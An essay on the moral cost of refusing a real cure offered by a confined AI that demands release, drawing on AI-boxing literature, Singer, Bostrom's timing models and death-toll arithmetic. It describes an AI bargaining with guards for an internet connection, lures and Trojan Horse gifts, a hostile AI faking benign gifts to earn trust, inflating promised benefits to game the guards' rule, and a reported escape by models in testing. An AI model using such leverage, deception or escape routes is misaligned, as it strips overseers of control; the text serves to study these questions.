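# The moral cost of refusing real cures and discoveries offered by a confined AI

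## A confined AI, its guards and an offer that is real

A confined AI is an artificial intelligence system that can affect the world only through what it tells the people who question it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from doing serious harm, have discussed this arrangement for decades. It is attractive because people could learn from a machine far more capable than they are without giving it any means to act on its own. But a machine worth questioning may know something that would save lives, such as the cure for a disease, and withhold it until its guards agree to free it. If the guards refuse, people whom the cure would have saved will die, and confinement may seem to wrong them. Whether it does depends on who is responsible for those deaths and on what sort of proposal the AI has made.

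### Oracles, and the reasons for confining one

A question-answering AI of this kind is usually called an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. In some designs, users can ask only questions from a list they agreed beforehand. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compared oracles with "genies", which carry out commands, and "sovereigns", which pursue broad aims on their own initiative. According to the online reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, he counts even a pocket calculator as a very narrow superintelligent oracle. He uses the term for both a mere tool and a rational agent that can act only by answering. Only the agent can bargain, because a tool like a calculator has no use for freedom.

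Building an AI with good aims might make confinement unnecessary, but Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom say that making sure of those aims has proved considerably harder than people expected. A superintelligent system, one that far outthinks any human, would have great power to steer the future towards whatever aims it had. In the meantime, people who cannot tell what the AI would do with its freedom can confine it and still use its answers.

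They thought such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, and the debate over oracles continues. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats their warning that isolation gives little assurance if the AI's aims conflict with those of its users. It adds that an oracle's advice can change the outcomes it is about. People act on what an oracle tells them, so even a confined oracle can affect the world through its answers.

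The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had made much the same point two decades earlier. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought this impractical. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited communication with masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he wrote, the prisoners could surely devise some "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Vinge's prisoner never asks for anything, but the example shows that the pressure on any such arrangement comes from the masters' desire for the advice. They would be much safer if they ignored all of it, but then they would have no reason to keep the prisoner.

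Some researchers hope to build an oracle that would never bargain. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) contrast their approach with older work that tried to contain a superintelligence after it was built. They propose to train a system to estimate how likely statements are to be true, and never to reward it for the effects of its answers on the world. If the design succeeds, the predictor will have no stake in outcomes and so no motive to withhold a cure. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, hopes it will help with discoveries in medicine and other fields (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). However, the proof rests on assumptions about training and does not cover larger systems that act in the world and use the predictor as a part. One stage of the design also has requirements but no finished algorithm.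 The moral problem concerns the older kind of oracle, an agent with its own aims that is kept behind a barrier.

### Guards and release

A guard is a person who has a duty to keep the AI confined and who could release it or help release it. The operator who reads the answers at a terminal is a guard, and so is the manager who could approve a new connection. A cleaner who could carry a phone into the wrong room is not a guard, because keeping the AI confined is not the cleaner's duty. An outside inspector who has duties towards the project but could not help release the AI is not a guard either.

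Release means ending the confinement, or granting access or powers that amount to ending it. In the AI industry, a company "releases" a model when it lets customers use it. Some current models are unreleased in this commercial sense but hardly confined at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe that the public can safely have their strongest models. Some people there want to reserve future models for internal use, and the companies already publish discoveries from models that they withhold. But a model that customers cannot buy may still have a great deal of contact with the world. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to offer its Model 2 to outsiders. The company's own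 staff, however, used it heavily for coding, generating data and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, and an oracle in the strict sense does none of these things.

### A treatment for cancer, and four ways of offering it

Suppose an AI with its own aims can communicate with its guards only in text. It has worked out a treatment for a common cancer, and the treatment works. It will explain the treatment in full only if the guards give it an open internet connection. The guards would have difficulty confirming that the treatment works before they receive it, but that is a separate problem, and the moral problem is sharpest if they have no doubts.

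Giving a capable AI a network connection amounts to releasing it, because it can reach so much else through the internet, though the request may sound small next to a cure for cancer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that the company meant to keep off the internet got on to it during security tests in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems. In the cancer case, the guards would deliberately grant the internet access that those models got against their developer's intentions.

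The case is imaginary, and the medicine in it is more advanced than today's. NDTV Profit's *Google DeepMind's New AI Model Helps Make Resistant Cancer Cells More Vulnerable* (2026) describes a recent example of what AI can contribute. Researchers used a model called CellGemma to run more than a million simulations, covering nearly 20,000 human genes and 15,000 small molecules, and identified drugs that might make resistant tumours easier to attack. In the laboratory, the drugs enabled modified immune cells to kill thyroid cancer cells that had resisted them. The research has not yet tested the treatment in patients. Anyone can download CellGemma for free and run it on a single workstation, so using it doesn't require bargaining with anyone.

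The AI might instead hand over the treatment as a free gift, demanding nothing first. The patients then get their medicine and the AI stays confined. If it asks for an internet connection a week later, perhaps as thanks, the guards can refuse without taking the medicine away from anyone.

In the case as first described, the AI will hand over the treatment only if the guards give it the connection it demands. If they refuse, patients go without the treatment. The treatment depends on the connection only because the AI has set that condition, and nothing in the drug's chemistry or the patients' needs requires it.

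A third possibility is a bare plea, in which the AI has no finished treatment to trade. It argues that it could find cures for many diseases if it had data, laboratories and people to work with, and that each month of confinement therefore leads to more deaths. If the argument is correct, confinement itself causes these deaths, and they would continue even after the guards obtained any one cure.

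Last, the offer may be a lure, meaning it is false or a trap. The treatment may do nothing, or it may shrink the tumour, but following the instructions also gives the AI a way out. Vinge's "helpful advice" is a lure even if it helps, because the people who act on it end the confinement without deciding to.

A genuine offering is a cure or discovery that works and hides no trap, whatever the AI wants in return. Free gifts and conditional offers, in the sense used above, are both genuine offerings. Guards cannot tell a real cure from a false one by the terms of the offer, because a lure can also be presented as a gift or a bargain.

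### The role-play rules of 2002

An early and influential version of the situation is a game called the AI-Box Experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superhuman AI, published its rules in 2002. He meant it for people who could not imagine any argument that would make them let an AI out. One player plays the AI and the other plays the "gatekeeper", the only guard. They talk in a private text channel for at least two hours, and the AI's player wins only if the gatekeeper freely decides to release the AI. Neither player may bribe the other with real money, but the AI can promise anything within the fiction.

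Yudkowsky's rules specifically mention a cancer cure. If the gatekeeper demands one before he will consider release, the AI's player may declare that the AI has supplied it, and both players must then treat the cure as real. The gatekeeper may not claim that he tested it and the patients died, because the AI's player also decides the result of every test. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent gatekeepers from easily avoiding the conversation by demanding things no human player can supply, but the rule also removes the most convenient ground for refusing. He kept deceptive gifts for a separate variant, in which the AI can also win with a "Trojan Horse gift" and a third person judges whether the gatekeeper has fallen for it.

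In Yudkowsky's example the guard demands a cure before releasing the AI, whereas in the cancer case the AI demands release first. The two cases are otherwise similar. Yudkowsky gives his gatekeeper both the sole power and the recognised right to decide, so the gatekeeper cannot claim that the choice was someone else's. The gatekeeper may also refuse for good reasons, for bad reasons or out of stubbornness, so he cannot lose if he keeps refusing. The game gives little help in deciding whether he ought to refuse, because the patients are fictional and the stakes in the first two games were $10 and $20.

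In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky says he played the AI in five games. The AI was released in three and stayed confined in two. In his own rules, he describes such results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### Why a genuine offer is harder to answer

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that an oracle this powerful "can literally offer us the world", and added that even genuine altruism is no defence. Choosing guards whom nobody could buy may therefore not protect a project. A guard who cares nothing for money or power may care very much about strangers with cancer, and so may find a cure harder to turn down than a selfish colleague would.

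When the offered cure is a lure, the guards need to find out that it is fake. Chemists can examine the compound and doctors can run trials, and once they have shown that the treatment is worthless, the guards can refuse it without harming any patient. Skill at detecting fraud doesn't help the guards when the treatment is genuine. The stronger the evidence that it works, the more certain they become that refusing it will leave people to die who could have lived.

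A working drug is evidence of the AI's knowledge but provides very little evidence about its aims. An AI that tells the truth about cancer could still do great harm with an internet connection, so the guards can believe what it tells them about the treatment and still have the same reasons to confine it.

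## The argument that refusal costs lives

In the cancer case, the AI has a treatment that works but will explain it only if the guards give it an open internet connection. The argument that the guards would be wrong to refuse has six premises.

1. The treatment works.
2. If the guards comply, patients will get it.
3. If the guards refuse, patients will never get it, or will get it later.
4. In the meantime, people will die whom it would have saved.
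5. People ought to prevent deaths when they can do so at a smaller moral cost than the deaths themselves.
6. Complying has a smaller moral cost than the deaths.

Therefore the guards ought to comply, and it is wrong of them to refuse.

The first four premises are factual, and premise 5 is moral. Premise 6 is partly factual and partly moral, because it depends on what the AI would do with an internet connection and on how much the resulting danger matters compared with the patients' lives.

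The assumption that the treatment works establishes only premise 1. The AI might accept the connection and withhold the treatment. Or it might hand over the treatment and then do so much damage that hospitals could not use it. A drug takes years to test and make, and premise 2 holds only if the world stays orderly enough for that work. Anyone who thinks release is very dangerous therefore has reason to doubt that complying would save the patients, and also to doubt that it would be worth the risk.

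### Singer's principle and the drowning child

The best-known defence of a principle like premise 5 is the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He was writing about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. His principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. In his example, a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant next to a child's death.

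Singer's version rejects several excuses a guard might give for refusing. The patients may be strangers on another continent, but Singer gives distance no moral weight. The presence of other guards who could open the connection does not weaken a guard's duty either. If several people stand around the pond doing nothing, each has as strong a duty to the child as he would have alone. Singer also denied that this kind of help is charity, which people may praise but nobody has to give. The argument needs that denial for its last step, from "the guards ought to comply" to "it is wrong of them to refuse". Someone who thought saving strangers was admirable but optional could accept that complying would be good and still think a guard who refused did nothing wrong.

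The pond is an easy case because the rescuer loses almost nothing. Singer listed what would count as a comparable sacrifice: causing something else comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. A guard could appeal to any of these. The connection may lead to a disaster, and opening it breaks a duty that the guard has accepted. If the man at the pond could reach the child only by opening a sluice that might flood the village downstream, he could not apply Singer's principle until he had judged how likely the flood was and how many people lived in the village. The guards are in the same position, and how they should weigh a chance of disaster against lives they could save is a separate question.

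Singer also offered a weaker version, which requires us to prevent very bad things only when doing so sacrifices nothing morally significant. This version does not require the guards to comply, because confinement protects people and giving it up is clearly a morally significant sacrifice. Singer thought the stronger version was correct. But in a later postscript replying to the philosopher John Arthur, he accepted that a full account of "moral significance" would require a whole ethical theory, and he left readers to supply their own within limits. The truth of premise 5 therefore does not settle whether premise 6 is true.

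Singer considered an objection close to the guards' reason for refusing. Some people argued that famine relief only postpones starvation, because a growing population will run out of food in a few years anyway. He agreed that the evidence for this was good but denied that it excused anyone from acting. He thought those who believed it should work for population control instead, unless they considered such work wrong or harmful. If he was right, guards who refuse the AI because of what it might do later still have a duty to the patients, and should look for the cure by other means.

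### How many deaths a refusal would cause

The easiest death tolls to find overstate how many lives a cancer drug could save. More than 150,000 people die every day, or about 55 million or more a year, but that counts deaths from all causes. *Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026), from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), estimates 9.8 million cancer deaths in 2024. WHO and IARC's *WHO calls for urgent action as new cancer cases are projected to* (2026) puts the toll at more than 26,000 a day. A separate analysis, described in *Cancer deaths expected to rise to over 18 million in 2050*, estimated 10.4 million for 2023. Ten million a year is a fair round figure for all cancers together, but the AI in the cancer case offers a treatment for only one.

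The number of lives lost through a refusal is roughly

deaths per year × years of delay × reach.

The deaths are those from the disease the treatment cures. The delay runs from when patients would have got the treatment if the guards had complied to when they get it anyway. Reach is the share of the deaths the treatment would prevent. A drug that cures 80% of the people who take it and reaches 75% of those who need it has a reach of 60%.

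Suppose the AI had a cure for every cancer, refusing it delayed the cure by five years, and the cure would have reached 60% of the people who died of cancer in that time. At 10 million cancer deaths a year, the refusal would lead to 10 million × 5 × 0.6, or 30 million deaths. For a single cancer that kills a million people a year, the same delay and reach would lead to 3 million deaths.

The delay is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because it depends on how soon someone else would find the cure. The journalist Kelsey Piper, according to Slow Boring's *Can AI Cure Cancer?*, expects people to go on curing cancer at about the rate of the last 40 years. At that rate, the guards might be turning down something that nobody else would find for decades. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most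 major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, and if other AI systems can do this work without anyone releasing a dangerous one, a refusal would delay a cure by ten years at most and perhaps much less. Someone who expects a lot from AI in medicine generally therefore has less reason to value this particular offer.

Even the word "never" in premise 3 may be too strong. If a molecule can cure a cancer, chemists may eventually find it without the AI's help. They may also look harder once they know it exists, and the AI reveals at least that much to the guards by making a credible offer.

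#### Trials and manufacture

Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than $2 billion, according to Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?*, which draws on a Goldman Sachs report. Fewer than 10% of the candidates that enter preclinical testing (the stage before trials in people) are approved. That failure rate doesn't apply to a treatment we assume works. But doctors and regulators wouldn't know that it works, so they would still run trials, and factories would still have to make it.

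The years spent testing a drug usually shouldn't be subtracted from the delay caused by refusal, because the drug has to be tested whoever discovers it. If trials and manufacture take eight years and the guards comply now, patients get the drug in year 8. If the guards refuse and a university laboratory finds the same drug five years from now, patients get it in year 13, five years later. The delay shrinks only if testing gets faster in the meantime. If the university's trials and manufacture took six years, its drug would arrive in year 11, and refusal would have delayed the drug by three years.

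Slow manufacture has a similar effect. The drug might reach few patients at first and take a decade to reach 60% of its potential. If the rollout would be just as slow after a later discovery, the total loss is still 60% of five years of deaths, spread over a longer period.

Testing does change who dies because of a delay. People who die of cancer this week would die whatever the guards decided, since no untested drug could get to them in time, so a guard who pictures a patient in a hospital bed is probably picturing someone the treatment could not save. If the guards hesitate for a day over a cure for all cancers and then comply, nearly 16,000 more people die, assuming the cure reaches 60% of patients. Those deaths come some eight years later, and many of the people who will die are healthy today.

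By then, cancer will probably kill more people each year. The Union for International Cancer Control's *IARC releases GLOBOCAN 2024* (2026) reports a projection of 17.5 million cancer deaths a year by 2050 on current trends. If deaths rise in a straight line from 2024 and testing takes ten years, cancer would kill about 14 million people a year during a five-year delay. The refusal would then lead to 42 million deaths instead of 30 million.

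#### How many patients a cure reaches

Many people already die of cancers that medicine could have prevented or treated. Hyuna Sung of the American Cancer Society estimates that nearly half of all cancer deaths could be avoided by changing risk factors, and that early detection and timely treatment could prevent a substantial share of the rest. The world's age-adjusted cancer death rate fell by 24% between 1990 and 2023, but *Cancer deaths expected to rise to over 18 million in 2050* attributes the fall mainly to richer countries. A reach of 60% is therefore optimistic for an expensive drug that must be taken in a hospital, though it might be too low for a cheap pill.

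| Assumptions | Deaths per year | Delay | Reach | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure for all cancers | 10 million | 5 years | 60% | 30 million |
| Same cure, higher toll after ten years of testing | 14 million | 5 years | 60% | 42 million |
| Same cure, reaching half as many | 10 million | 5 years | 30% | 15 million |
| Same cure, rediscovered sooner | 10 million | 2 years | 60% | 12 million |
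| Cure for one common cancer | 1 million | 5 years | 60% | 3 million |

These sums count every life equally, though a cure may give a child 70 more years and an old man only two. Counting years of life would better reflect that difference, but the loss would still be very large. Arithmetic errors can make the argument look about ten times stronger than it is, but correcting them does not refute it.

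### The debate over slowing AI

The same reasoning is common in the debate about whether to slow AI development in general. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* disputes the argument that if superintelligent AI really can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down is "essentially letting people die". When campaigners called for a moratorium in 2023, one reply on social media was that people with a terminal illness could not wait for it to end. Some supporters of slowing down accepted that this was a real harm but still thought the danger of an irreversible catastrophe was too great.

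In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) went further, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling deaths that a prevented AI could have averted "a form of murder". Premise 5 doesn't support a charge of murder, because it concerns a failure to save people, and many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die. Andreessen can easily defend premise 6, because he lists the claim that technology is always about to ruin everything under the heading "Lies". If there is no serious danger to weigh against the deaths, almost any number of them is enough to condemn delay.

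By the autumn of 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, was proposing a slowdown, and the replies were more specific. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026), a September opinion piece, warned that a slowdown could lead to missed insights and late diagnoses. It pointed out that US regulators had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026, and in September authorised a model that recognises heart attacks the usual criteria miss. However, Amodei wants to slow the most capable general models, which are very different from a model that reads heart traces, and developers could hold those models back without affecting the devices. The piece's example of OpenAI's work on antibiotics is stronger, because researchers there are using a general-purpose model, and a slowdown might delay a drug.

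In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever*, wolajacy (2026) argued that a pause would probably not stay short, because investment has driven much of the recent progress and the momentum would be hard to restart once lost. In the terms used above, people who choose a two-year delay may get a twenty-year one. This is a serious point against a pause, though it rests on a forecast of how investors would behave.

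Amodei accepts nearly everything these critics say about the benefits. His father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later, and he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. But he wrote in September that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the July break-in by OpenAI's models showed what a badly behaved group of more capable models might do. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because the benefits are so great.

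On the figures above, if slowing AI by one year delayed a cure for all cancers by a year, 6 million more people would die. Anyone who shares Amodei's hopes for medicine has to count such deaths against a delay. Amodei can accept them only because he thinks the danger is greater, so he disagrees with Andreessen about premise 6.

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist whom Amodei once mentored, would gain more than most people from a cure for cancer. She carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of several cancers, as she explained in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026). Surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, and carriers like her have a one in four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40. She still hoped for delays in AI development. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, because the data come from experiments and clinical trials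 that cannot run at the speed of a computer, and because researchers have yet to make full use of the AI they already have. She would cheer for more powerful systems if all they did was cure cancer, but she thinks their other effects are arriving too fast for anyone to make sure they are good.

Her essay shows that people can support caution even when they have something to lose from it. It can't show that other patients ought to agree, since she can accept a risk for herself but not for them. She also describes a case in which caution hindered medical research. Anthropic feared that people might use its model Fable 5 to develop biological weapons, so at first it blocked answers to most basic biology questions, and for a time the model was less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors.

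Others think the choice between caution and cures is partly false. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing in Townhall in November, proposed that developers spend at least 75% of their computing power on serving businesses, researchers and the public, and much less on building AI that improves itself. He wants the US government to direct some of that computing power to cancer research. If the plan worked, the most dangerous research would slow down while medical research sped up. But it would work only if today's models, or modestly improved ones, are good enough to find the cures.

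### Delaying a technology and refusing a cure that exists

Some differences between the guards' choice and the choice between fast and slow AI development make refusal harder to defend for the guards. Someone who wants to slow AI can reply, as Pierson does, that the cures may not come. Any estimate of the lives lost to a slowdown should therefore be multiplied by the chance that faster development would have produced the cure. If that chance is one in ten, a loss of 30 million lives becomes an expected loss of 3 million. In the cancer case the treatment already exists and works, so the guards cannot apply this discount, although they may still doubt that the AI will hand it over.

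A slowdown can also end once it has served its purpose. Developers use the time to make their systems safer, and then they look for the cures. Refusing keeps the AI confined, but it gives patients no date to expect the treatment unless somebody is working on another way to get it.

In other respects, the guards' refusal is easier to defend than a slowdown of AI. Slowing AI as a whole could delay thousands of discoveries at once, while turning down one AI's offer leaves every other laboratory free to look for the same drug. Slowing research also need not involve a bargain with anyone, whereas the guards face an agent that has the treatment and could give it away today, but they would have to release the agent to get it. Someone could therefore oppose every proposal to slow AI research because people would die during the delay, and still think that the guards should refuse.

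## Weighing lives saved against the risk of release

Premise 6 holds that complying has a smaller moral cost than the deaths it would prevent. If the guards count only lives, they can test it with a short calculation. Let L be the number of people the treatment would save, D the number a catastrophe would kill, and q the probability of catastrophe that release adds. Complying saves L people and costs q × D lives in expectation, meaning on average over many cases like this one. So complying saves more lives only if

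q × D < L, or q < L/D.

L was 30 million for a cure for all cancers that a refusal would delay by five years. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so if the catastrophe would kill them all, the break-even point is 30 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.37% (roughly 1 in 270). A guard who thinks release adds a 1% chance of extinction should expect 82 million deaths from it, and by this rule he should refuse. If he puts the added chance at 0.1%, the expected deaths fall to 8.2 million and he should comply.

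The lives saved should be weighed only against how much accepting the AI's offer raises the probability of disaster. If another laboratory's AI is likely to escape next year and do the same damage, refusing this offer prevents less harm than it seems to.

The break-even point also depends on the other assumptions. If there is only an even chance that the AI will hand over the treatment once it has its connection, the break-even point halves to 0.18%. For a single cancer, where refusal would lead to 3 million deaths, it is 0.037%. Counting years of life instead of lives also lowers it, because cancer mostly kills older people. If a cured patient gains 15 years on average and a victim of the catastrophe loses 40, it falls to 0.14%. But if the worst the AI could do is kill 100 million people, it rises to 30%.

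### When future people count

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a further loss. On a person-affecting view it is not, because only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count morally. On an impersonal view, the lives those future people would have had count as well, so D grows enormously while L stays much the same.

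| Lives lost in the catastrophe | D | Break-even risk for 30 million lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive now | 8.2 billion | 1 in 270 |
| The same, plus 100 billion future people | 108 billion | 1 in 3,600 |
| A long future | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 330 million |
| A future among the stars | 10²³ | 1 in 3 quadrillion |

The last two rows use Bostrom's numbers. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, which implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives. The figure of 10²³ is from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), which supposes that 10 billion people could live around each of the 10¹³ stars in our supercluster of galaxies.

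That paper argues that, for a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being, whether humanity ever settles the stars matters far more than when. If so many people could live there, each second's delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even on Bostrom's most cautious estimate. But galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically speed up or slow down technology only by years or decades. Bostrom therefore concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a reduction of half a millionth of a percentage point would justify delaying the whole of civilisation's expansion by five years, and a far smaller reduction would justify delaying one drug by the same time.

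Someone who accepts an impersonal view can still doubt these numbers. An AI that destroyed humanity might build a civilisation of its own, and if its members had lives worth living, the loss would be smaller. Also, nobody can forecast much about the next million years.

Bostrom also considered what follows if only existing people count. If none of them will live to see the distant future, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be a very great disaster, but he thought it comparable in scale to poverty and disease. But if some of them might live long enough to enjoy that future, they have a reason to want technology to advance quickly, because they could die of old age first. He concluded only that a person-affecting utilitarian must balance speed against safety.

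### A person-affecting case for high risks

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the lives superintelligence could save against the risk of building it. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day without it.

His simplest model has two options: launch superintelligence now, or never. Without it, the average person alive today has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

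(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x can be as high as about 97%.

The limit is this high almost entirely because the model assumes 1,400 years of life. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. A cure for cancer wouldn't stop people ageing. If it added three years to average remaining life, the limit would be 1 − 40/43, or about 7%, and even that assumes nobody would ever find the cure otherwise. The simple model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life, that a year in the distant future is worth as much as next year, that nothing worse than death can happen, and that waiting never makes the launch safer.

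His later models relax some of these assumptions. When safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, the best delay depends on the initial risk and the speed of progress. The figures below are from the forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk if launched now | No safety progress | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
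| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 99% | Never launch | Wait 35.5 years | Wait 15.9 years | Wait 4.9 years |

The eight-month wait is easy to check roughly. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year makes the launch about two percentage points safer. About 2.5% of people die in that year, and a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting deprives about 2% of the population of their chance of a long life. The gain and loss are nearly equal, and waiting stops being worthwhile after a few months.

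Bostrom then considers people who care less about years far in the future. If the value of a year falls by 3% for each year they must wait for it, the best time to launch with a fixed 50% risk changes from "now" to "never". It changes back to "now" if life after the launch would be twice as good as it is today. He also considers that a tenth extra century may matter less to someone than the first, which makes the best policy somewhat more cautious.

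The model most relevant to confinement separates building the system from deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready, because researchers can then study the actual system under controlled conditions. If a system is ready today and carries a risk of 20% or more, the best pause in his two scenarios is between 1.3 and 6.3 years. He advises developers to build the system quickly and then be ready to pause before full deployment. But he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as a short one becoming permanent, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

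A confined AI has been built but not deployed, which is the stage when Bostrom thinks a pause does the most good. Guards who agreed with everything in his paper could therefore refuse to release it today, though they would need a plan for what came next. Bostrom also notes that longer delays could become optimal if medicine greatly reduced the death rate before deployment, and that the breakthrough might come from a specialised use of the AI that didn't require full deployment. So a cure that the AI gives away, or that the guards obtain without releasing it, would give them more time to keep it confined.

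### Objections to the calculation, and Bostrom's replies

Häggström was shocked that a leading advocate of reducing existential risk wrote the paper. He objects that it leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about, and that it measures people's well-being rather than their preferences. He doubts that ordinary people, offered a life of 1,000 years, would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. The paper also does not address consent. Häggström thinks unanimous consent is too much to ask, but that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. If he is right, it is even harder to see how a few guards could have the authority to take that risk for everyone.

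He also expects readers to treat the paper as a case for speed, while Bostrom can reply that he was only following one assumption to its conclusion. Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more complex and more plausible view, and it is worth knowing what each part implies. He agreed that people want their children to have happy lives, which favours waiting, but said they want the same for their parents, which favours speed. On consent, he replied that a patient may decide about an operation and still want someone to analyse the odds.

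The commenter habryka thought the view too implausible to be worth extending. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they cared only about their living citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but habryka's point was that hardly anyone is indifferent to extinction, and even a small concern for the future changes the results a great deal. Another commenter rebuilt the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years. The longer wait lowers the risk at release from about 19% to about 6%, and these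 people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

Another critic observed that the simple model does not distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from a deal that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the deal monstrous. Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. He said the model shows only that life expectancy rises, and leaves out, among other things, how the gains and losses are distributed. This is a fair defence of the model, but it means guards cannot use its figure as a limit on the risks they may take.

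Bostrom told the forum that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to make a point. In November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, he called a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years "a quite conservative lower bound". According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, when Steven Levy of Wired pointed out that extinction would also mean no more births, Bostrom said this had concerned him greatly but that the paper was about people now alive.

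Guards who share his view of future people still have to estimate q, and the AI's offer can lead them astray in two ways.

### A demand is evidence about the AI

A guard who estimated the danger before the AI said anything should revise that estimate when the offer comes, because the AI's demand is evidence about what kind of AI it is.

Suppose that 10% of AIs like this one are hostile, and that 90% of hostile AIs and 10% of benign ones would demand release in return for a cure. Among 1,000 such AIs, 100 are hostile and 90 of those make the demand. The other 900 are benign, and 90 of those make it too. Half of the 180 AIs that demand release are therefore hostile, so a guard who hears the demand should raise his estimate of the chance that the AI is hostile from 10% to 50%.

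If a hostile AI with an internet connection has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the added risk from release was 1% before the demand and is 5% after it. The guard needs that risk to be below 0.37%. After the demand, release would meet that threshold only if a hostile AI had less than about a 0.7% chance of killing everyone.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely a hostile AI is than a benign one to make the demand. If 45% of benign AIs would make it too, the chance of hostility rises only from 10% to 18%. A benign AI might well ask to be released because it believes, perhaps correctly, that it could cure more people if it were free. It is harder to see why a benign AI would withhold a finished treatment while patients died, although it might do so if it thought this was the only way to save many more. Offering a cure only in exchange for release is therefore probably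 stronger evidence of hostility than simply asking for release.

By the same numbers, a gift with no demand attached suggests that the AI is benign. Of the 820 AIs that make no demand, only 10 are hostile, so the chance of hostility falls to about 1%. But a hostile AI that understood this reasoning would also make no demands, or would give away a cure to earn trust, so guards shouldn't rely on that 1% if they think the AI can predict how they will judge it.

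Bostrom uses the same kind of reasoning in his model of safety testing. The developers begin by treating risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% as equally likely, so their average estimate is 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. On those assumptions, a single failed test raises the average estimate to about 80%. A demand for release is in effect a failed test, even though the guards did not design it. Bostrom concludes that developers should launch soon if tests go well and wait if they don't, rather than set a fixed date.

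### An offer whose size the AI chooses

The break-even rule has another weakness when the AI knows that the guards use it. The more lives the AI says it will save, the more risk the rule allows, and the AI can claim any number. If the guards reveal that they put the risk at 5%, the AI needs to promise to save 410 million lives, or 4.1 billion if they put it at 50%.

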